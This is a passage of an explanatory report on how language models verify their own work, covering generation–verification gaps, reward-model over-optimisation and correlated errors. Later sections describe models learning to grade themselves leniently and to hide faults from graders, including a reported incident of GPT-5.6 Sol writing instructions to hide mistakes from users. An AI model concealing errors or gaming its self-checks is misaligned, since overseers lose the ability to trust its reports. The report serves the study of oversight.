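- For a written verdict, the model explains its judgement and then answers "correct" or "incorrect".
- For a written score, it explains its judgement and gives a mark from 1 to 10.
- In a tournament, it compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance.

The smallest models gained almost nothing from any of these. For written scores, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, while the absolute gap showed no clear trend.

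The multi-round experiment used four Qwen-1.5 models. The table shows their results on GSM8K before any self-improvement.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, written verdict | Relative gap, written verdict | Gap, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.2% | 4.1 points | 14.1% | 7.2 points |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.8 points | 7.8% | −2.0 points |
| 32B | 70.3% | 3.1 points | 15.3% | −0.2 points |
| 72B | 74.6% | 3.6 points | 21.8% | 4.8 points |

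In each round, the model filtered its own answers and trained on the ones it accepted. The updated model then generated and filtered the answers in the next round. With written verdicts, the gap was close to zero within two or three rounds, and it closed about as fast in the largest model as in the smallest. On the MATH problems, it took four rounds.

Multiple choice gave the 7-billion-parameter model a larger gap at first, but it almost disappeared after one round. Song and colleagues found that multiple choice immediately pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%, while written verdicts improve most questions a little. The size of the initial gap is therefore a poor predictor of how long the verifier will stay ahead.

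The procedure never rewarded the model for checking well. The verifier changed only as a side effect of learning to answer, so the experiment measures how quickly the verifier loses its lead without verifier training. It can't show how long co-training might extend that lead.

### Why the lead ran out

The researchers also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a question is right. It rose from round to round for small $k$, as it should when a model improves, but fell for large $k$ because the model stopped producing some rare correct answers.

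This loss barely shows in average accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly 3% of the time, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right. If that 3% falls to 0.5%, average accuracy on the question drops by only 2.5 points, but the chance that the verifier has a right answer to select drops to 27%.

Song and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with two fixed verifiers. When they filtered with the true answers, pass@k no longer fell at large $k$. When they filtered with the 72-billion-parameter model, about ten times the generator's size, pass@k fell again, because on some questions the generator converged on wrong answers that the larger model marked correct.

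Davidson and colleagues cite a formal model of these dynamics based on a "solver–verifier gap". A simpler, separate calculation shows why two or three rounds can use up the verifier's lead. Suppose 50% of a generator's answers are right, 40% contain errors that the verifier catches 80% of the time, and 10% contain errors that it can't recognise. The verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of those with errors it can't recognise. The generator learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly.

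| Round | Right answers | Recognisable errors | Unrecognised errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 22.6 points |
| 2 | 72.6% | 12.9% | 14.5% | 8.1 points |
| 3 | 80.7% | 3.2% | 16.1% | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 82.7% | 0.7% | 16.5% | 0.5 points |

Accuracy levels off at 83.3% because filtering never changes the ratio of right answers to errors the verifier doesn't recognise. The verifier regains its lead only when it learns to recognise more errors. If outside labels taught it to reject half of the errors it had been approving, the gap in round 4 would be 8.0 points instead of 0.5.

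Repeating the same check is unlikely to keep the verifier ahead. When Song and colleagues had models check the same answer 64 times, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time for most answers. Combining different kinds of check worked better. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points on GSM8K, and accepting only answers that passed three methods raised it to 3.7. They tested this for only one round, so combining checks may only delay the loss of the verifier's lead.

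### Frozen and updated verifiers in test-time training

TTRL-CoCoV, the system in which Li and colleagues compared frozen and updated verifiers, does train its verifier. It is a version of TTRL, and the share of a question's 64 answers that agree on the most common one serves as the model's confidence:

- At 60% or more, the majority answer becomes the label, and the verifier practises on this question.
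- Below 40%, the verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. The most common answer that passes more than half of its checks becomes the label. If none passes, the system skips the question.
- In between, the majority answer becomes the label and the verifier plays no part.

These rules follow from measurements of where the verifier helps. On low-confidence questions, labels chosen by the verifier were more accurate than majority votes, by over 5 points at the peak. At medium confidence, the advantage was close to zero. Averaging over all questions would hide this difference.

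The verifier earns 1 for a verdict that matches the label, −0.8 for a false accept and −0.3 for a false reject. If an answer has a probability $p$ of matching the label, accepting it is the better choice when

$$p - 0.8(1-p) > (1-p) - 0.3p$$

which means $p$ must be above 58%. The reward therefore makes the verifier slightly stricter than an even-handed judge, which would accept anything above 50%.

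The comparison used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a single pass through 14,000 mathematics problems, with no separate rounds. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35%, while the updated verifier's fell throughout training. The generator trained with the frozen verifier did worse on all five benchmarks. The difference was especially large in pass@16, which on AIME25 reached 47.0% with the updated verifier and 28.8% with the frozen one. The untrained model scored 31.6%, so training with the frozen verifier reduced the share of problems the generator could solve within 16 attempts.

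The verifier's error rates are weaker evidence than these benchmark scores. Li and colleagues don't specify whether they scored the verdicts against true answers or labels the system chose. If they used those labels, the error rate could fall because the verifier had learned to agree with the majority.

Their figures for false accepts are also hard to interpret. The heavier penalty reduced the "false positive ratio", which they don't define, to about 0.6. If this is the false accept rate, the verifier still approved about 60% of wrong answers, and filtering could multiply the odds of a right answer by at most 1.7. If it is the share of the verifier's mistakes that are false accepts, the verifier could still be very accurate. Reporting the share of wrong answers that the verifier approved would have settled this.

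### Refreshing the reward model with new labels

Many developers update their verifiers through iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the generator trains to raise the reward model's score. After enough training, the score usually keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Iterated RLHF collects new comparisons on the latest generator's answers and trains a new reward model on them.

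Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this solves the problem. Their generator had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A fixed model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. In each of four rounds, the current generator wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the large model chose the better one, and the researchers trained a new reward model on these choices. They then trained the generator against the new reward model for 6,000 steps. They repeated the whole experiment eight times for most settings.

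Over-optimisation fell with each round but never disappeared. In the first round, the large model's score for the answers collapsed once the generator had moved far enough from its starting point, but in the fourth round it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the large model, because average scores hid part of the remaining problem. The two distributions moved apart again late in every round, even when their averages were close. The highest scores matter most because the generator learns to produce outputs that receive them.

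The results depended on what each round kept from the earlier ones:

- Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By round four it had about 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so some of the advantage probably came from having more data.
- Training only on the latest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first round. Since the number of labels was the same, this is good evidence that fresh answers help in themselves.
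- Restarting the generator from its original parameters in every round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous generator, over-optimisation returned in the second round, and the large model's average score for the answers stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

The last result weakens the case for a lasting lead, because the reward model did best against a generator with only one round's worth of training beyond its starting point. Kirchner and colleagues also restarted their provers in every round, so neither experiment shows a verifier keeping up with a generator that keeps improving.

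The large model is also a learned judge, so its scores only approximate human preferences. Results improved with 160-million-parameter reward models, so they might level off later over four rounds with larger models.

### A gap that closes and reopens

*The Future of Facts* follows the gap through ordinary training on facts, without any self-improvement. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and fine-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. They tested the models with direct questions and with candidate answers to confirm or reject, half of them wrong. The models learned to confirm facts before they could produce them, and the gap usually closed with more training, though not in every model. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, for example, kept a gap throughout. The training loss fell smoothly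 as the gap opened and closed, so neither change could be detected from the loss.

The researchers then continued training on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off. The gap widened because the generator got worse, which is the last case in the table of combinations. A developer who tracked only the gap could mistake this for an improvement in the verifier.

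Next they changed the answers to some facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models began to give the new answers, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new ones and the old ones. Tests on current outputs would miss this fault because the generator no longer writes the old answers. A fixed test set would reveal it if the developers had updated its labels.

Large commercial models have similar gaps. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If those rates held for its own answers, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores and a model may find its own mistakes more convincing.

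Asking the models to reason for longer didn't close the gap. For facts covered more in the training data, such as recent share prices, both abilities were high and the gap was small.

### How long the studies ran

The next table compares the scale of the four studies and the state of the verifier's lead at the end of each.

| Study | Generator | Length | New information for the verifier | Lead at the end |
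|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7B to 72B | A handful of rounds | None | Near zero after two to four rounds |
| Li and colleagues | 4B | One pass through 14,000 problems | The system's own labels | Verifier still improving, but no record of the gap over time |
| Wolf and colleagues | 410M | Four rounds | 1,000 outside comparisons per round | Better than at the start, with little gain after round three |
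| Davidson and colleagues | 3B to 14B | Repeated passes through the same facts | The facts themselves | Usually closed, then reopened by forgetting |

None of these studies shows the verifier staying ahead while the generator keeps improving. The two that updated a verifier during reinforcement learning measured different things over short runs, and in the more successful version of iterated RLHF the generator was repeatedly reset to its starting point. A convincing test would train both models continuously for many more than four rounds and report the relative gap on held-out questions after each round.

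The best evidence from a long run is still AlphaGo Zero, whose search had a large lead at the end of 40 days of training, though the rules of Go gave a correct result for every game.

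## Can trained self-verification replace an independent check?

Most of the work that language models do has no rules like those of Go to settle the result, so an independent check takes people, special software or another model. A check is independent here if its judge shares neither parameters nor training rewards with the generator. Developers would save a lot if they could train a model to check itself and then rely on its verdicts. That plan needs four things to be true:

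1. The self-verifier is accurate on the answers the model writes now.
2. Its misses don't cluster on the model's own errors.
3. Training doesn't reward leniency.
4. The model reports the faults it finds.

### Accuracy on the model's own work

Training a model on verdicts improves its judgement, but on problems unlike their training problems, the verifiers from both RISE and CoVerRL often did no better than always giving the same verdict. NVIDIA's proof system also overestimated its own score at IMO 2026.

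Among tests that don't involve co-training, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful on hard material. It uses 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it contained an error or built on one. Then 29 verifiers judged the same steps. The best, GPT-5, had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, which is the average of the share of right steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. Weaker verifiers accepted almost everything. The scores of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and caught 14% of the wrong ones.

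Pandit and colleagues also compared how well each of the three generators solved a problem with how well it judged its own solution. The models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right, which the researchers take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a verifier that approves every step judges correctly the same share the generator got right, so the comparison shows only that the models usually did better than if they had approved every step.

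Nobody can confirm the first premise from the verifier's own verdicts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied a common way to save money, in which a small model answers every question and a verifier decides which answers to replace with a larger model's. The small model was then trained on the corrections. The questions were mathematics problems with known answers, which were hidden from the verifier. The verifier's verdicts implied that about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong, and this figure barely changed, while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. This was a single training run with a separate, fixed verifier, but the gap is too large to be chance, and a self-verifier's verdicts would be no better evidence of its own accuracy.

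Even a developer who wants to do without independent checks needs some to show that the self-verifier works. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong, someone would have to check about 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no errors. The result holds only until the next round of training, which changes both the verifier and the answers it judges.

### Do misses cluster on the model's own errors?

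A verifier that misses many errors may be lenient towards any model's answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguished this general leniency from a specific weakness for the model's own mistakes. They tested six open models that answer questions about medical images, using five datasets. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh session, they accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones.

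Every model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The statistical analysis accounted for some verifiers being more lenient than others and some models' errors being more convincing to every verifier. Even so, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. A model that accepts half of comparable errors by others would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

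Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their first attempt, they repeated the same error, or gave a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. S2R's verifiers had a milder form of this weakness. They accepted more wrong answers when they solved a problem again than when they checked the answer directly.

Such misses also persist when a model uses its verdicts to revise its answers. Over five rounds of answering and checking, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but accepted. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them.

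The evidence from mathematics is mixed. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be harder to spot. GPT-5 didn't have the same difficulty with its own solutions.

A second medical study shows more clearly how much depends on the verifier's strength. *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that prompts a verifier model with several kinds of question about an answer and combines the replies into a risk score. One kind tests whether the verifier can describe the evidence in the image without seeing the answer. The table gives the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance.

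| Model that wrote the answers | Same model verifies | GPT-5.4 verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.648 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.645 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.642 | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.801 | 0.801 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that every model does worst on its own answers, but their figures don't support this for GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 on its own answers and 0.799 on Gemini's. Most of the difference between the columns could come from GPT-5.4 being the strongest verifier. The other three models do seem to have particular trouble with their own errors. Claude, Gemini and Qwen scored 0.689, 0.735 and 0.712 when verifying all four models' answers together, 4 to 9 points better than on their own answers alone. This comparison is rough, because mixing answers from models with different error rates can itself change the score.

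None of the models in these three studies were trained jointly as generator and verifier, so the results describe models before co-training. Co-training could reduce the clustering, because models that Chen and colleagues trained to judge their own mathematics solutions also became better at judging another model's, so they had learned more than their own habits. It could also make the clustering worse if the verifier's own verdicts supply the labels. Repeating the six-model comparison before and after co-training would show which effect is larger.

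### Improving the check without a second model

Some of the weakness comes from how the model checks. Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck, which uses the same model throughout, without further training, and rechecks only the answers that the model has already accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into one neutral question about the image, such as which side a lesion is on.
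2. In a fresh session, the model answers that question without seeing either answer.
3. The model decides which of the two answers this observation supports. If it doesn't support the original answer, the model withdraws its approval.

The second answer doesn't count as a vote. Its only use is to show what the model needs to look at.

Averaged over the five datasets, the false accept rate fell from 73% with ordinary self-checking to 40% with MirageCheck. The reported averages imply that the share of right answers accepted also fell, from 84% to 62%. Acceptance by ordinary self-checking therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.15, and acceptance by MirageCheck by about 1.6. At 41% accuracy, roughly where these models started, 45% of the answers accepted by ordinary self-checking would be right, compared with 52% for MirageCheck.

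In the five-round test, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checking and stayed at 41.3% with MirageCheck. MirageCheck prevented the decline but didn't improve the models' answers. Medical images are a hard case for self-checking, since false accept rates were 22 to 34 points higher on medical questions than on general ones.

### What a second model adds

If a model's misses cluster on its own errors, the obvious remedy is to have a different model check its work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and talk scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. (This is not the Song who measured the generation–verification gap.) Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed the work.

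Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models, so a second model's findings do differ somewhat. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

That gain of 14 percentage points may owe more to GPT-5.4's skill than to its independence. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors that could be compared, and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better at reviewing Claude's work than Claude itself was. The numbers are also uncertain because software matched findings to planted errors, sometimes by line number alone, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

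The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. If the two reviewers' misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Other studies suggest that such overlap is normal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set, in which most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

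Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for shared developer, design and size. A strong verifier from another company therefore gives better judgement, but it is less independent than the change of company suggests.

Shared errors also distort measurements. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the same company, because both gave the same wrong answers. They underrated more accurate models, which were right on questions the judges got wrong. An outside model used to grade a co-trained generator and verifier could likewise overrate the generator while it was less accurate than the grader, then underrate it once it became more accurate.

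Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which model was right. Models may share fewer errors when they write long proofs or programs, where there are more ways to go wrong than on a multiple-choice question.

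### Stronger verifiers, larger panels and random audits

Rajput and colleagues tested how well a fixed verifier catches errors as the model it checks improves. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, check answers to school mathematics problems from Qwen models of increasing size. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are more convincing. The verifier and the Qwen models came from different companies, and this independence did not prevent the problem.

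A better verifier helps. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all the answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the right ones. A company that pays for a larger model to replace every rejected answer would lose much of the saving from using the smaller one.

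Panels and audits are the other options. Rajput and colleagues compared them only in a simulation. The generator was a simple classifier, and the verifiers approved anything in a randomly chosen "blind" region. With one verifier, 25% of the answers delivered after training were wrong. The table shows what each remedy achieved.

| Remedy in the simulation | Wrong answers delivered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
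| One verifier | 25% | One check per answer |
| Four verifiers, any of which can reject | 14% | Four checks per answer |
| True labels for a random 40% of answers, used in training | 22% | Outside labels for 40% of answers |
| Perfect verifier | 0% | Not available in practice |

The panel's result depends on the independent blind regions that the researchers gave the verifiers, and real models don't meet that assumption. Suppose two verifiers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both. If the second verifier misses 70% of the errors the first one misses, 28% get past both.

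Random audits did poorly because most of them covered answers that the verifier already judged correctly. In the image-generation experiments, by contrast, outside scores for one image in 16 were enough, and the scores were more useful when they went to the most suspicious images. An audit that measures the error rate still has to be random, since a sample of suspicious answers would overstate it. Developers therefore need two kinds of outside check, one aimed at likely errors for training and a small random one for measurement.

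### Does training reward leniency?

Training doesn't reward a model for judging its own work leniently when ground truth decides the reward for a verdict, as in RISE and RL^V. Leniency is rewarded when the model's own approval is the reward, as Africa and Ting found with self-graded summaries and Dash and colleagues found with checklists. A stop-gradient only partly fixes this, because the generator and verifier still share parameters.

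A separate frozen verifier can't become lenient, but it can still be a poor judge, as Dash and colleagues found when they used a copy of the starting model as the verifier.

### Will the model report what it finds?

A model can detect a fault in its work and still not report it in its answer. Rewards for accurate self-judgement discourage this, but only on tasks where something can check the judgement. DeepSeek's proof generator received a higher reward for reporting that a proof had failed, provided that the verifier could detect the failure. A model that works for hours on a research task may skip a source or invent a missing number, and a grader that reads only the final report may not detect either.

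Suppose an answer with a hidden fault earns a reward of 1 if the grader misses the fault and 0 if it doesn't. If the grader catches 30% of such faults, concealing one earns 0.7 on average. If admitting the fault earns 0.5, training favours concealment. Raising the reward for admissions above 0.7 would remove that incentive but would also weaken the incentive to do the task properly.

OpenAI has experimented with separating the two rewards by training a model to confess. The model first answers, then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The report's reward depends only on its honesty, and its contents can't change the answer's reward. In the example, the answer earns 0.7 on average whether or not the model confesses, and an honest confession earns a separate reward.

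But something still has to judge whether the confession is honest. If the judge can't detect a fault, a confession that omits it may receive as much reward as one that includes it. Training can therefore directly reward confessions only of faults that an outside check can find, and developers must hope that the habit carries over to other faults. Moonshot relied on the same kind of carryover when it trained Kimi K2's critic on checkable questions and used it on essays. A model also can't confess an error it hasn't noticed, so confession doesn't address the clustered misses that Jin and colleagues found.

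During training, when a task was too long for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to hold in memory, the model wrote summaries to continue from, and some of these contained instructions to hide mistakes from the user. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, a Turkish news report from September 2026, this happened in 2.15% of the model's summaries and in 0.27% of those by the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI assessed that misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training. A separate monitoring system found the problem on July 9, nearly six weeks after the training run had finished.

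### When a self-check is the better choice

The strongest argument for self-checks is efficiency. A model that checks its own work saves memory and, as in the image experiments, time. A check that takes little compute can be run on every answer, whereas people can read only a sample.

A model may also have information that no outside reviewer has, such as a record of whether it ran a test or guessed the result. A reviewer who sees only the finished work has to infer this. In Song's experiment, reviews in the session that had produced the work were no better than reviews in a new session. But the experiment couldn't have shown the benefit of this information, because Claude planted the errors afterwards in separate sessions, so the original conversation held no clues to them. The benefit disappears if the model has a reason to conceal what it did.

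The third argument is that the developer of a leading model may have no better judge available. GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy of the 29 verifiers in *Hard2Verify*. In the *PROVE* experiments, GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the next best verifier scored 0.735 on the combined set. Replacing GPT-5.4's self-check with an independent check by a weaker model would probably let more errors through. In Song's experiment, Claude was the better reviewer of its own programs, scoring 40.7% on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude scored 24.5%.

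These are good reasons to let a model check and revise its work before anyone else sees it, but much weaker reasons to let it certify the result or label its own training data, because an error it can't recognise goes unrecorded. Where no stronger judge exists, a weaker independent one can still provide some of the missing evidence, just as an outside jury rejected the flawed proof that all of NVIDIA's own verifiers had passed.

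### What developers said in 2026

Developers who published their training methods in 2026 still used outside graders for their final results, even when a model's verdicts supplied the reward. NVIDIA, for example, did so at IMO 2026.

In September 2026, OpenAI published six incidents, including the hidden instructions in GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries, under a new framework for what it calls misalignment reports. As quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, the company said that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that people outside AI companies "can examine for themselves". It also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

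According to *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI's framework for disclosing incidents covers failures that cast doubt on a safeguard or an alignment method, and behaviour that contradicts a published safety assessment. A self-verifier found to approve its own model's errors could fall into either category. OpenAI decides which incidents meet the criteria, so outsiders can examine what it discloses but can't tell from the reports alone what it has missed.
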